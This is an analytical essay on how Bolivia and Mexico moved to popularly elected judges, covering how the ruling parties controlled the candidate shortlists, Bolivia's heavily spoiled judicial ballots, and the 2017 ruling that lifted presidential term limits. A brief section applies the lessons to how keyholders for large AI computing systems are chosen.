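# Popular election of judges in Mexico and Bolivia as a route to capture, and what it means for electing AI compute keyholders

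## Judicial independence, capture and the case for electing judges

In most countries, governments, parliaments or specialised councils appoint judges, and citizens have a say only through the politicians they elect. In 2011 Bolivia became the first country in the modern era to elect national judges directly, as CIVICUS Lens notes in *Mexico's judicial elections consolidate ruling party power*. Mexico followed on a much larger scale in 2025, with a plan to elect its whole judiciary. In both countries a dominant party largely controlled who could stand, and people still disagree about whether the elections gave power over the courts to citizens or to the party. The disagreement also matters for a newer idea, that voters should choose the people who control access to the largest AI computing systems.

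Under Bolivia's 2009 constitution, voters elect the members of the Supreme Court, the Plurinational Constitutional Tribunal, a court for land and environmental disputes, and the council that oversees the judiciary. They have voted in 2011, 2017 and 2024. Movimiento al Socialismo (Movement Toward Socialism), or MAS, was the ruling party for most of the years from 2006 to 2025. Its leader, Evo Morales, was president when the judicial elections began, and it lost power in November 2025, when Rodrigo Paz's government took office. Candidates reach the ballot only if two-thirds of legislators shortlist them, a stage called pre-selection. In 2011 MAS had a two-thirds majority by itself, so it could nominate judges unilaterally, as Driscoll, Nelson and Ríos-Figueroa (2025) point out in *Mexico's Judicial Elections and the Politics of Reform*. In practice, every winner that year had the government's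 approval.

The Morena party has governed Mexico since 2018. Its founder, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, was president until 2024 and clashed with independent institutions throughout his term, especially the courts after they blocked several of his reforms. Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidency for Morena in June 2024 with nearly 60% of the vote. That September, the party and its allies used their two-thirds supermajority in the legislature to amend the constitution and replace appointed judges with elected ones. The change covers about 5,800 posts, roughly 1,800 federal and 4,000 state, and voters filled about half of them in June 2025. The executive, the legislature and the judiciary each named an evaluation committee to screen candidates, and Morena controlled the first two committees.

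### What a constitutional court does

A constitutional court rules on whether laws and official acts comply with the constitution, and it can strike down those that do not. Bolivia has a separate Constitutional Tribunal for this work, while in Mexico the Supreme Court does it. But a court cannot enforce its rulings itself. In *The Federalist 78*, a 1788 defence of the proposed US constitution, Alexander Hamilton called the judiciary the weakest branch of government because it controls neither the army nor the budget and needs the executive's help even to carry out its judgments.

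A government may want to control such a court to stop it from blocking laws, but a friendly court can also do things that the government could not easily do itself. Landau and Dixon, in *Abusive Judicial Review*, describe courts around the world that have ended presidential term limits, banned opposition parties and repressed legislatures that the opposition held. With a favourable ruling, a president who stays past a term limit can claim to be following the constitution rather than openly breaking it.

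Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, gives insurance as one explanation for why governments ever leave courts alone. Parties that expect to lose some elections want independent courts to protect their rights when they are out of office. A party that expects to keep winning has much less reason to want them.

### Independence and accountability

Judicial independence means that judges decide cases without fear of those in power. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985) extend this to pressure "from any quarter", which includes donors, criminals and angry crowds as well as presidents. Independence is a means to fair judgment under law. *Methods of judicial selection & their impact on judicial independence*, an essay on US courts, concludes from this that independence does not include a judge's freedom to favour friends or sell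 verdicts. The essay also distinguishes the judiciary's ability to resist the other branches from a single judge's ability to decide a case without threats. A country could protect its courts' budget and jurisdiction and still have judges who are afraid when they decide cases.

In many jobs, being accountable means being dismissed for poor results. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The principles of judicial accountability* describes this as what some people call "sacrificial accountability" and gives football managers as the example. It suits judges poorly, because a judge who can lose the post over an unpopular ruling has a reason to avoid such rulings. Judges can also answer for their work when they give reasons in public, when higher courts reverse them, and when disciplinary bodies punish misconduct. But discipline fails if judges go easy on their colleagues, a danger that the Venice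 Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, takes seriously in *Judicial Appointments* (2007). It proposes a balance in which judges do not police themselves alone. Much then depends on who does the policing, and on whether they punish bribery or rulings they dislike.

### The case for election

Supporters of Mexico's reform began with the complaint that judges answered to nobody. Gobierno de México's February 2024 slides, *Reforma al Poder Judicial*, give "democratic legitimacy" as the purpose of electing judges. That July, the lawyer Rodríguez Gómez (2024) made a fuller argument at a forum in the Chamber of Deputies, in *La propuesta de elección por sufragio de ministros, magistrados y jueces*.

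In the speech, Rodríguez Gómez argues that judges exercise political power because they issue orders that other people must obey, and that in a democracy political power comes from elections. A second argument is that judges bring their own values to the bench, and citizens, any of whom may one day stand before a judge, ought to know those values in advance. Rodríguez Gómez answers the objection that judging is too technical for voters by arguing that governing and legislating are just as complex, and nobody proposes to stop electing presidents. Mexico has also elected judges before. The 1857 constitution had electors choose the Supreme Court, and the state of Nuevo León elected its judges directly until 1967.

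Another argument for elections is that appointment kept the judiciary a closed elite. Rodríguez Gómez argues that the lack of open and transparent appointment methods in practice shut out anyone from outside the court system. The argument has some merit. Before the reform, according to Driscoll and colleagues, it took about 15 years of experience to become a federal judge, and much of the route ran through lower posts in the courts. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, opposed the reform, but conceded in *Reforming justice or undermining it?*, an essay for OpenGlobalRights, that corruption and undue influence remained a problem under the old system. She defended that system on the grounds that candidates had to sit written and oral exams, parts of them anonymous, and that the bench was improving as a result.

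Public trust in Mexico's judiciary was low before the reform. In Latinobarómetro surveys from 1994 to 2018, an average of 26% of Mexicans had some or much trust in it, and in 2017, 71% of respondents told the national statistics institute that corruption there was very frequent. Ríos-Figueroa, who cites both figures, cautions that respondents did not distinguish federal judges from state judges, prosecutors or even police officers. That weakens the figures as an argument for the reform, which replaced judges but left prosecutors in place.

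The supporters' best argument is probably that appointment is already political. Under the old rules, the president sent the Senate three names for each Supreme Court vacancy and the Senate picked one, so a new justice might feel indebted to both when deciding their cases. Evidence from the United States, where some states elect judges and others appoint them, gives this worry some support. Shepherd (2009) examined virtually all state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 and found that the prospect of reappointment also influences judges' votes in many types of cases. Supporters see voters as a source of authority outside the legislature. Driscoll and colleagues report that advocates in Mexico, Bolivia and the United States all promised that direct election would free judges from partisan appointment.

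Rodríguez Gómez argues that election does not compromise independence, because a judge who departs from the law shows a defect of character, whatever the method of selection. This is hard to reconcile with the speech's complaint that appointed judges owe political debts. If character settles the matter, appointed judges of good character would not favor those who appointed them either. Rodríguez Gómez does not rely on voters to judge competence, and proposed that every candidate first pass an exam.

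### The case against

The classic objection to electing judges is that courts must sometimes rule against majorities. Publius argued that a constitution that forbids certain laws is worth little unless someone can declare those laws void, and that the danger comes from the public as well as from politicians. A passing mood can lead a majority to oppress "the minor party in the community", and judges have to hold firm until it ends. Publius thought this was compatible with democracy because the constitution expresses the will of the people, while a statute expresses only the will of their agents. A court that prefers the constitution therefore sides with the people, who remain free to change it by the proper procedure.

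*The Federalist 78* predicts that judges elected for limited terms would be too inclined to "consult popularity". The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago cites modern studies that support this, in which elected US judges change the severity of their sentences as an election approaches. But the essay's objection is mainly to temporary tenure. It also condemns periodic appointment by a president or a legislature, because judges would try to please whoever renews them. A single long term without re-election would address much of this objection.

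It would not meet the other objection, that a check on power needs a different source of authority from the body it checks. L21's *Who controls power?*, an essay on the Bolivian and Mexican elections, applies this argument to countries with strong presidents who claim to speak for the people. If the same voters, mobilised by the same party, choose the president, the legislature and the judges, one surge of support for that party can decide all three elections, leaving nobody who is independent of the president.

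The Venice Commission notes that constitutional courts need more democratic legitimacy than ordinary ones because they annul the acts of an elected parliament, so cutting them off entirely from voters and their representatives is unattractive. For the councils that help choose judges, the commission prefers that parliament elect some of the members by a qualified majority, such as two-thirds, so that the government has to compromise with the opposition. This works only while the governing party and its allies fall short of the threshold. MAS could reach it alone in Bolivia in 2011, and Morena could reach it with its allies in Mexico in 2024, so neither needed the opposition's agreement.

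Supporters and opponents of judicial elections both want judges who do not owe their positions to the governing party. Supporters expect voters to choose such judges, but voters can do so only if the ballot includes candidates the party did not pick. International standards do not decide between election and appointment. The UN principles cover judges "whether appointed or elected" and require any selection method to guard against appointments made for improper motives.

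### Capture and how to detect it

Capture happens when a formally independent body comes to serve the party or person it is meant to check. A bench is aligned if the ruling party backed its members or if they regularly decide in its favour. Outsiders can observe alignment, but capture is a claim about why judges behave as they do, so agreement with a government does not by itself prove it.

O'Donohue, in *How Courts Undermine Democracy*, traces capture to selection rules that concentrate power in one actor or group. This use of "capture" is broader than the definition above because the group may also be outside the elected government, so a captured court may be independent of the government and still damage democracy. Supporters of judicial elections could fairly say they feared this from an entrenched legal elite. O'Donohue proposes spreading the power of selection among several actors,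 which a popular vote may or may not do.

Three kinds of evidence help: who nominated the judges, what ties they have to the party, and how they rule.

Nominations are the easiest evidence of capture to check, because they leave a public record, but also the weakest, since somebody has to nominate every judge. The Cato Institute's *Maintaining Judicial Independence and the Rule of Law*, testimony to a US congressional hearing on "court capture" during Donald Trump's first term, questioned whether the phrase meant anything more than that a president had got many judges confirmed. Trump had just over 200 confirmed by then, compared with 262 for Jimmy Carter and 383 for Ronald Reagan. Control of nominations is stronger evidence when one party holds every route to the bench and the opposition cannot nominate anyone. Even then, it shows only an opportunity for capture, because judges can rule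 against the people who chose them.

Party ties include membership, past government posts, campaign work and endorsements. *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn 2023) discusses partisan identity among the ways to gauge what judges want. But a party in office for a decade or more will have employed a good share of the country's public lawyers, so an old government job may be little evidence of loyalty. Other ties are hidden from voters. Mexico barred judicial candidates from stating a party affiliation, so the ballot looked neutral even though the ban did not make the candidates neutral. Some judges also share a party's outlook out of conviction and will often rule its way without pressure. Their independence depends on whether they would still rule against the party when the law required it.

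Rulings come closest to answering that, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Governments are often right on the law, so a count of government wins is a poor measure. The count also misses what happens before a case reaches court. Publius observed that legislators who expect resistance from the courts soften their bills in advance, so a strong court might uphold nearly every law it reviews. Under a captured court, the opposition may stop suing, and the cases the government would have won never enter the count. Ideal point estimates, which place judges on a political scale according to their votes, are more refined, but they depend on disagreement among judges and reveal almost nothing about a court that always votes together.

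The most useful cases for distinguishing capture from sincere agreement are those in which the ruling party's interest conflicts with the settled reading of the law and the people in power have a lot at stake. Reversals are especially useful, because sincere agreement is harder to believe when a court abandons its own precedent just as the ruling party's needs change, as L21 alleges Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal did on presidential re-election. No single ruling will settle whether a court has been captured. The case for capture is strongest when nominations, ties and rulings all support it.

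### Keyholders for AI compute

The same problem arises for AI compute keyholders. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI systems. A compute keyholder is a person who must give cryptographic approval before anyone may use a large AI computing system for a given purpose. In a threshold scheme, any *k* of *n* keyholders must approve before an action can go ahead. With nine keyholders and a threshold of six, someone needs to win over six keyholders to force an approval through and four to block one (*n* − *k* + 1). The threshold protects against capture only if the keyholders decide independently. If the company or government they are supposed to restrain picked all nine, it could get six approvals from people loyal to it, even if the cryptography worked perfectly. So the method of choosing keyholders matters as much as the threshold,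 and a public vote helps only if the company or government being restrained does not also write the list of candidates.

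## Bolivia's first election of its high courts, 2011

On 16 October 2011 Bolivians elected 56 members and alternates of their highest judicial bodies, choosing among candidates whom MAS legislators had approved. About four in five registered voters turned out, and most of them cast blank or spoiled ballots. The winners still took office in January 2012.

### What the constituent assembly wanted

Politicians had always appointed Bolivia's top judges. Historically the executive held that power, as in nearly every Latin American country, according to Pásara's *Judicial Elections in Bolivia*, which links it to the courts' long record of inefficiency, corruption and political interference. By the time a constituent assembly met in 2006 to write a new constitution, the legislature was making the appointments. The MAS members who held a majority in the assembly blamed this system for tying judges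 to parties. *Elección de jueces de las altas cortes por voto popular* (Asbún, 2025) quotes Idon Chivi, a MAS adviser, who called a direct vote the only way to stop parties and families from sharing out judgeships. The head of the assembly's judicial commission, also from MAS, argued that the more say the people had in choosing judges, the more independent those judges would be.

The commission's minutes show little about how carefully its members considered this. Pásara found that the members were mainly concerned with how much weight to give a candidate's Indigenous background relative to professional merit.

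Legislators appointed the Constitutional Tribunal that began work in 1999. Asbún, who wants to end judicial elections, credits it with staying independent of politicians and protecting rights. But its last member resigned in May 2009, two years before the election. A law of February 2010 let Morales name interim judges to 18 vacant posts in the high courts and the judicial council. About 5,640 cases were then waiting at the Constitutional Tribunal and more than 5,000 at the Supreme Court, according to the *Informe de la Misión de Observación Electoral* (2012), by observers from the Organization of American States (OEA in Spanish).

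The new constitution opened four bodies to election. Each full member has an alternate, who also comes from the popular vote.

| Body | Full members | Alternates | Who votes | Candidates shortlisted in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 9 | 9 | Each of nine departments, for its own seat | 48 |
| Constitutional Tribunal | 7 | 7 | Whole country | 28 |
| Agro-Environmental Court | 7 | 7 | Whole country | 28 |
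| Judicial Council | 5 | 5 | Whole country | 14 |

Members serve a single six-year term. Asbún thinks this is too short, because a judge who will soon need another public job has a reason to please the government.

### From 581 applicants to 118 names

The Legislative Assembly called for applications in May 2011 and gave people 28 days to apply. Applicants could not belong to a party, and could not have led one or stood for one in the previous five years. The rules also required applicants to know two official languages, but the Assembly suspended that requirement for the first election. In all, 581 people applied.

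Two joint committees of the Assembly checked the applicants' files. Any citizen or group then had seven days to challenge a candidate with evidence, and nobody could appeal the committees' rulings. The OEA observers watched this stage and found that the working groups used different methods, so they accepted some applicants and rejected others on the same kind of evidence.

In the interviews, each candidate drew two questions at random from a bank supplied by universities. They had 20 minutes to answer, and some finished in two or three. The committees did not mark the answers, so candidates who did very well went forward on equal terms with those who barely knew the job. The constitution required merits to be graded, but the Assembly's internal rules required only a report on them. Asbún argues that the lack of grades let the governing party pick whomever it liked.

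The committees sent 348 names to the full Assembly, which cut them to 118 between 12 and 15 July. Each name needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present, or 111 of 166 if all 130 deputies and 36 senators attended. MAS had two-thirds by itself and approved all 118 as a bloc, while three opposition parties cast null votes in every round. If the opposition had held 56 seats, enough to block any name at full attendance, it could have rejected every list until MAS accepted some of its candidates.

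The size of the shortlists also limited voters' choices. The Assembly shortlisted 14 people for ten posts on the Judicial Council, so voters could reject only four. The Supreme Court list had 48 names for 18 posts, but each voter saw only the four or six candidates from their own department.

Asbún concludes that the public merely ratified the legislature's choice. Lima Magne (2024), who stood for the Supreme Court in La Paz in 2011, instead describes screening by legislators followed by a universal vote as an innovative alternative to the earlier model. Some of the elected judges whom Pásara's team interviewed also rejected the claim that politics had decided the shortlist. Their objection is plausible as a point about motives, since a party can nominate good lawyers. But MAS had approved every winner, so the nomination process aligned the bench with the party from its first day.

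### An election without campaigning

The constitution disqualifies judicial candidates who campaign. It makes Bolivia's electoral authority, the Tribunal Supremo Electoral, solely responsible for publicising their merits. A 2010 law went further and banned candidates from giving interviews about the post or discussing their candidacies at public forums. The Assembly lifted those extra bans in May 2011, less than five months before the vote, but the core of the prohibition stayed. No person or organisation could campaign for or against a candidate, even online or by text message, and the media could not publish polls of voting intentions. (Mexico later let its judicial candidates campaign, within limits.)

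The restrictions were reasonably meant to keep the contest from resembling a party race and to give candidates equal access to voters. But they left voters dependent on a single source of information, the electoral authority, and the governing party had a large say in who ran it. The Assembly elects six of the authority's seven members by a two-thirds vote, and the president appoints the seventh. In 2011 the presidential appointee, Wilfredo Ovando, headed the authority. Global Voices' *Bolivia* (2011) reported that he had strong ties to MAS.

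The authority, the Tribunal Supremo Electoral, put a lot of effort into informing voters. It printed more than three million information booklets and broadcast short programmes on television and radio, with radio versions in Aymara, Quechua and Guaraní. Candidates had about a minute each to present their merits. The ballots carried photographs and numbers, as the samples in Driscoll and Nelson's *Data Archive* show. Even so, a voter had to choose among roughly 70 national candidates as well as the local ones, with no party labels. The authority conceded in its annual report for 2011, *El ejercicio fundacional de la democracia intercultural*, that voters were not used to comparing professional merits and found such information cold. Government and opposition sources both told Pásara that voters had too little information, though government officials blamed the difficulty of reaching everyone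 equally rather than the ban.

Opponents of the ban thought it violated the constitution's own guarantee of free expression, while the electoral authority thought the rules balanced the ban with that guarantee. No court could settle the matter, because the interim judges on the Constitutional Tribunal could decide only cases filed by 7 February 2009, before the electoral rules existed.

Politicians campaigned anyway. In the week the Assembly chose the shortlist, the opposition began urging people to spoil their ballots. Government leaders urged them to cast valid votes. The election was supposed to have no parties in it, but at an event in August Morales predicted that "we'll win with 60 to 70 percent" and with 90 to 100 percent in peasant communities. He also likened the vote to a referendum on the government.

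The election came soon after police cracked down on Indigenous protesters marching in defence of TIPNIS, a national park and Indigenous territory through which the government wanted to build a road. LatinNews' *Morales encounters limits of 21st century Socialism* (2011) reported that week that the opposition had tried to turn the election into a plebiscite on Morales.

### The result, and why it stood

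The electoral roll had 5,243,375 names, and turnout was about 80%, similar to recent general elections. Voting is compulsory in Bolivia, so this turnout is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Asbún reports that 40.72% of the votes cast were valid, 18.5% blank and 40.78% null (spoiled), but does not specify which of the four contests these shares describe. In the Constitutional Tribunal contest, valid votes were a minority in every department, ranging from 25.1% in Beni to a high of 48.9%, according to the Tribunal Supremo Electoral's *Atlas electoral de Bolivia* (2017).

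None of this affected who won. The constitution gives the seats to the candidates with the most votes, and Bolivian law does not count blank or spoiled ballots as valid votes. It sets no minimum share of the vote for a winner and no minimum number of valid votes for the election as a whole, so 1% of voters could have filled all 56 posts if the other 99% had spoiled their ballots.

Cristina Mamani, the most popular candidate in the country, won a seat on the Judicial Council with 461,415 votes, or 8.8% of registered voters. Gualberto Cusi led the Constitutional Tribunal contest with 276,037 votes. Soraida Chánez won the last full seat on that court with 89,370 votes, or 1.7% of registered voters.

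Asbún suggests that the constitution could have required winners to get more than half of the votes, but that would not have worked with this ballot. Each person had one vote for the Constitutional Tribunal's seven full seats, so at most one candidate could have passed 50%. A more practical safeguard would be to rerun the whole process, including the shortlisting, whenever valid votes are less than half of those cast.

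According to AS/COA's *Widespread Voiding of Ballots Marks Bolivia's First Judicial Vote*, observers called the result the first electoral rebuff for Morales since the 2005 presidential election, while Morales praised the turnout. Herrera Áñez (2025), in *Las elecciones judiciales bolivianas son inconstitucionales*, calls it a political defeat for MAS, but everyone who took office came from the list MAS had approved. Opposition leaders demanded that the electoral authority's members resign, but the OEA observers found that nobody brought a legal challenge over the complaints about the judges' legitimacy.

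### Protest or confusion?

Voters and election staff had many reasons to be confused. Two-thirds of the citizens drawn by lot to run polling stations did not turn up, and their replacements had missed the training. The ballot listed candidates in columns, which caused confusion during the count. The day before the vote, 10,722 people called the electoral authority's helpline, compared with about 65 a day in early September. Officials later annulled the results of 36 of the 23,866 polling tables, 35 of them in Santa Cruz, and accused the staff there of inflating the number of spoiled votes. The observers wanted better evidence that this was deliberate, but 36 tables were too few to change the overall national results.

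The geography of the vote suggests that people spoiled their ballots mainly in protest. In the Constitutional Tribunal contest, spoiled votes were less common in remote areas of both Santa Cruz and Potosí, where the official information campaign had less reach. If most spoiled ballots were mistakes, one would expect higher rates in those areas. The percentages below come from the municipal counts in the Tribunal Supremo Electoral's atlas.

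| Area | Valid | Blank | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Santa Cruz | 29.7% | 10.9% | 59.4% |
| Rest of Santa Cruz department | 37.4% | 19.0% | 43.7% |
| City of Potosí | 21.8% | 13.5% | 64.7% |
| Rest of Potosí department | 55.1% | 21.0% | 24.0% |

Blank votes, by contrast, were more common outside the two cities. This suggests that much of the spoiling was deliberate rejection and that more of the blank ballots came from uncertainty. Municipal totals cannot prove this, because they do not show why individuals voted as they did.

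Surveys can get closer to that. The political scientists Amanda Driscoll and Michael Nelson used a nationally representative survey that asked people after the election how they had voted. In Driscoll and Nelson, in *Ignorance or Opposition?*, the method is a multinomial logit, a model for choices among more than two options. It gives a voter with characteristics *x* the following probability of choosing option *j* (a valid, blank or spoiled vote):

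P(*j*) = exp(*x*·β<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*x*·β<sub>*k*</sub>)

Each option has its own set of weights β, with one option as the baseline. Political knowledge can therefore have different effects on blank voting and spoiling, which a simple comparison of valid and invalid votes would hide. Driscoll and Nelson argue that blank and spoiled ballots can be distinguished from each other and carry political information, so analysts should not dismiss them as errors. One weakness is that the data are self-reported, and someone who was confused by the ballot may prefer to remember their vote as a protest.

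The reasons for the protest are less clear. Deheza's *Bolivia 2011* ranks the year among the most troubled of Morales's presidency, with conflicts over fuel prices as well as TIPNIS. Voters could have spoiled their ballots because they objected to the shortlist or because they were angry about the police crackdown, and both would have been counted the same way. The result was clearly bad news for the government, but it is weaker evidence that most Bolivians rejected the idea of electing judges.

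### How people chose among the candidates

People who cast valid votes seem to have favored candidates who shared their partisan and demographic traits (Driscoll and Nelson 2015, *Judicial Selection and the Democratization of Justice*). Party loyalty thus influenced the election even though the law had excluded parties from it. Support also varied widely by region. Efrén Choque, who won a seat on the Constitutional Tribunal, took 28% of the valid vote in Oruro but only 7% in Santa Cruz and 6% in Tarija.

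The order of names on the ballot also influenced the vote. The electoral authority drew the order by lot, so its effect is unusually easy to measure. A random draw does not favour able or well-known people, so if candidates in certain positions do consistently better, the position itself is probably the reason. In Bolivia's second judicial election, in 2017, ballot position was the strongest predictor of a candidate's share of the vote, according to municipal returns and survey data. This is what one would expect when voters know little about the candidates.

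Even a fair lottery among candidates doesn't protect against capture if one party has approved all the names, because whoever gets the lucky position will still be someone that party chose.

Reformers had promised that elections would raise confidence in the courts. Driscoll and Nelson found that confidence rose among government supporters but fell overall. That is a poor outcome for courts that settle disputes between the government and its opponents, because the losing side needs to believe the judges were fair.

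### Indigenous and female judges

The strongest argument for the 2011 election is the diversity of the new national courts, which Driscoll and Nelson describe as unprecedented. The shortlist had 59 women and 59 men. By the Tribunal Supremo Electoral's count, 44 of the 118 candidates identified themselves as Indigenous, half of them women. (Pásara gives a total of 22 Indigenous candidates, which is the electoral authority's figure for each sex.) Women won 12 of the 28 full seats, including four of the seven on the Constitutional Tribunal. Nueva Región reported that Mamani, the most popular candidate, was an Aymara lawyer from Oruro.

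Much of this came from the shortlisting rules, which required half of the candidates to be women and reserved at least eight of the 28 places on the Constitutional Tribunal list for Indigenous candidates. A legislature that appointed judges directly could follow the same quotas. But voters also played a part, because Indigenous candidates did especially well at the polls. Asbún, drawing on Pásara's research, notes that the four candidates with the most votes had all presented themselves as Indigenous through their dress and origins, and attributes this to the lack of other information. That may be part of the reason, but many Bolivians had never seen anyone like themselves on a high court, and they had reason to care about what they could learn from a photograph of an Aymara lawyer in traditional dress.

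Morales later dismissed even this achievement. Herrera Áñez quotes him as saying that they had brought the poncho and the *pollera*, the traditional full skirt, into the justice system "in vain". Critics also complained that the winners had too little experience or training. When Pásara's team studied the new courts in 2014, nobody had yet studied their work rigorously. The team read Constitutional Tribunal judgments and found several that went against the government, as well as a much-criticised decision that let Morales run for another term.

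## Bolivia's term-limit rulings and second judicial election, 2013 to 2017

The Constitutional Tribunal judges elected in 2011 ruled twice on whether Evo Morales could run for president again, which was probably the issue that mattered most to MAS. In April 2013 they let him seek a third consecutive term, and on 28 November 2017 they removed the limit on presidential terms. Five days later Bolivians voted on the judges' replacements, and about two-thirds of the ballots were blank or spoiled.

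### The limit and the 2013 ruling

Until 2009, a Bolivian president had to sit out at least one term before serving a second. Article 168 of the 2009 constitution sets a five-year presidential term and allows one consecutive re-election. Many in the constituent assembly had wanted to allow more, and its commission on the executive proposed unlimited re-election. Politicians added the limit later, in a deal to get the constitution approved.

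Morales first took office in January 2006, under the old constitution, and won a second term in December 2009, under the new one. A transitional clause in the new constitution counted earlier terms towards the limit, which should have ruled Morales out in 2014. The MAS-controlled legislature drafted a law that started the count with the 2009 election instead, and the tribunal approved it in Declaration 0003/2013. The judges reasoned mainly that the new constitution had refounded Bolivia as a new state, so a term in the old state did not count. A later Bolivian constitutional judgment rejected this reasoning and found that Morales had already used the one permitted re-election in 2009. The tribunal's reading might have been defensible if the constitution had not included the transitional clause.

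By the time Morales won again in October 2014, the tribunal was losing the members who had most opposed the government. Gualberto Cusi, Soraida Chánez and Ligia Velásquez had dissented in cases that affected the executive and had publicly complained that the government interfered in some of the tribunal's decisions. Legislators began impeachment proceedings after a 2014 order suspended a law while the tribunal reviewed it. According to Herrera Áñez, the Senate removed Chánez in January 2015 and Velásquez resigned. Cusi, who had won more votes than any other candidate for the tribunal, was seriously ill, so the Senate suspended his trial, but an alternate took over his seat anyway.

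### The 2016 referendum

Even under the 2013 ruling, Morales would have had to leave office in January 2020. MAS therefore proposed amending Article 168 to allow two consecutive re-elections instead of one. The amendment needed voters' approval, and they rejected it on 21 February 2016, so the limit stayed in place. Turnout was 84.45%, and 2,682,517 people voted no, or 51.3% of the valid votes. These figures come from complaints summarised in *Informe No. 121/24* (2024), a decision of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (CIDH).

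### How re-election became a human right

In September 2017 the MAS senator Nélida Sifuentes and eleven deputies asked the tribunal to set the term limit aside. The Legislative Assembly was supposed to defend the limit, but its acting president, José Alberto Gonzales, sided with the challengers and told the tribunal that no formality should narrow the people's choice of candidates.

Six judges signed the decision, the Tribunal Constitucional Plurinacional's *Sentencia Constitucional Plurinacional 0084/2017* (2017). The seventh, Efrén Choque, did not take part.

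The tribunal's judges began with Articles 26 and 28 of the constitution, which give citizens a broad right to take part in politics and suspend it only for treason, defrauding the state, or serving in enemy forces in wartime. They classed these articles as principles and the term limit as a rule, and held that principles prevail when the two conflict. Lawyers, however, usually read a specific provision as an exception to a general one, because the specific provision would otherwise have no effect. By its method, the tribunal could also have struck out the constitution's ban on re-electing its own members.

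The main argument came from the American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty. It went roughly like this:

1. Article 256 of Bolivia's constitution gives human rights treaties priority over the constitution whenever they grant more favourable rights.
2. Article 23 of the Convention gives citizens the right to stand for election. The law may regulate that right "exclusively" on grounds of age, nationality, residence, language, education, civil or mental capacity, or a criminal conviction.
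3. This list is closed, and having already served as president is not on it.
4. The Convention therefore grants a wider right to stand than Article 168 does, and the wider right applies.

The tribunal's argument depends on the list being closed, and it had some support for that reading. The Inter-American Commission had called the list closed in a 1999 report, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, had repeated the word "exclusively" in its judgments. But in *Castañeda Gutman v. Mexico* (2008), the court upheld a Mexican rule that candidates needed a party's nomination, which is not on the list either. The tribunal quoted that judgment, including a passage that lets states set reasonable and proportionate limits on political rights, and declared the judgment binding on Bolivia.

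The judges also found that the limit was discriminatory, because it barred a re-elected president while everyone else could stand, and that it served no constitutional value. In their view, unlimited re-election did not threaten rotation in office, since voters could always choose somebody else. This assumes that a sitting president gains no advantage from state media, public spending or the power to hand out jobs. Voters had also voted to keep the limit only 21 months earlier.

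The ruling left the text of Article 168 in the constitution but ordered that the Convention apply instead. Morales, whom voters had refused one more term, could now run indefinitely, as could governors, mayors, legislators and local councillors. In *Is there a Human Right to Indefinitely Run for Reelection?*, Cerqueira (2020) argues more generally that constitutional provisions should be changed only through the procedures for constitutional reform, not by courts using treaty review.

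Opponents of the ruling had nobody to appeal to. In March 2018 the courts rejected a claim to annul it. When a group of lawyers asked the tribunal to annul it in November 2019, the tribunal replied that they had no standing. By then Morales had used the ruling to run in the October 2019 election and resigned amid protests and allegations of fraud, which MAS denies.

### The Inter-American Court's answer

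Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about unlimited presidential re-election in October 2019, and the court answered in June 2021 with Advisory Opinion OC-28/21. According to the court's summary, *Unlimited Presidential Reelection Violates the Convention and the American Declaration* (2021), the judges found no independent human right to unlimited re-election in the American Convention, other treaties, regional custom or general principles of law. They defined unlimited re-election as staying in office for more than two consecutive terms of reasonable length.

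While the Bolivian tribunal had asked whether term limits were on the Convention's list of permitted restrictions, the Inter-American Court considered their purpose and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it. It held that term limits are compatible with the Convention if they are set by law, because they protect representative democracy in systems where presidents hold a great deal of power. It found no equally suitable alternative, and it considered the burden on the president and on voters who want the president to stay minor by comparison.

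The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also concluded that allowing unlimited re-election violates the Convention. It reasoned that a president's electoral advantage grows with time in office and that the opposition loses any clear prospect of governing. Long-serving presidents also get more chances to appoint people to the other branches, including those meant to check them. The court rejected the argument that voters should decide, saying that majorities and their representatives may not rewrite the rules of access to power for an incumbent's benefit.

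Two of the seven judges dissented from the advisory opinion. Santiago (2021) agrees with the majority about the rights involved but thinks the court exceeded its advisory role on one point. The opinion came more than three years after the Bolivian ruling, so it is better evidence that the tribunal was wrong than that its members knew they were wrong. A later bench of the tribunal accepted the opinion and dropped the 2017 ruling in December 2023 (El País, *El Tribunal Constitucional establece que la reelección indefinida no existe*, 2023).

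### The second judicial election

Even MAS politicians conceded that merit had counted for too little in the 2011 shortlist, according to the Organization of American States' expert mission report, *Elections of Authorities of the Judicial Branch*. For 2017 the Assembly added a written exam, with questions from university academics, and barred close relatives of legislators and the president. Applicants could earn 40 points for their CV, 30 for the exam and 30 for an interview. These changes were improvements on paper, but Herrera Áñez notes that the rules let applicants through with as few as 26 points out of 100, and that the interview consisted of three questions in five minutes.

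Opposition legislators withdrew from the pre-selection and called it tainted, while MAS called their withdrawal a political ploy. In June the Assembly had to void its call for candidates to the two highest courts because some departments lacked enough eligible women and Indigenous applicants. It loosened the quotas and moved the election from 22 October to 3 December. The 597 applications produced 96 candidates for 26 full seats and 26 alternates. MAS again had the two-thirds majority it needed to approve the list alone. Herrera Áñez reports that a sheet with the winning names was already circulating in the corridors when legislators voted.

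The Constitutional Tribunal grew from seven full members to nine, one for each department, so each voter now chose among four candidates from their own department.

For weeks, the opposition had been urging people to spoil their ballots, and the ruling on re-election strengthened the campaign. People demonstrated for and against the ruling in several cities, and protesters in Santa Cruz damaged the offices of the departmental electoral authority. Turnout on 3 December was about 84%. The figures below come from the Órgano Electoral Plurinacional's *Conozca los resultados oficiales de las Elecciones Judiciales 2017* (2017). Those for the Constitutional Tribunal and the Supreme Court are sums of the nine departmental counts.

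| Contest | Valid | Blank | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Tribunal | 1,845,400 (34.0%) | 820,032 (15.1%) | 2,757,124 (50.8%) |
| Supreme Court | 1,887,502 (34.8%) | 810,542 (15.0%) | 2,722,378 (50.2%) |
| Agro-Environmental Court | 1,899,017 (35.0%) | 739,666 (13.6%) | 2,784,214 (51.3%) |
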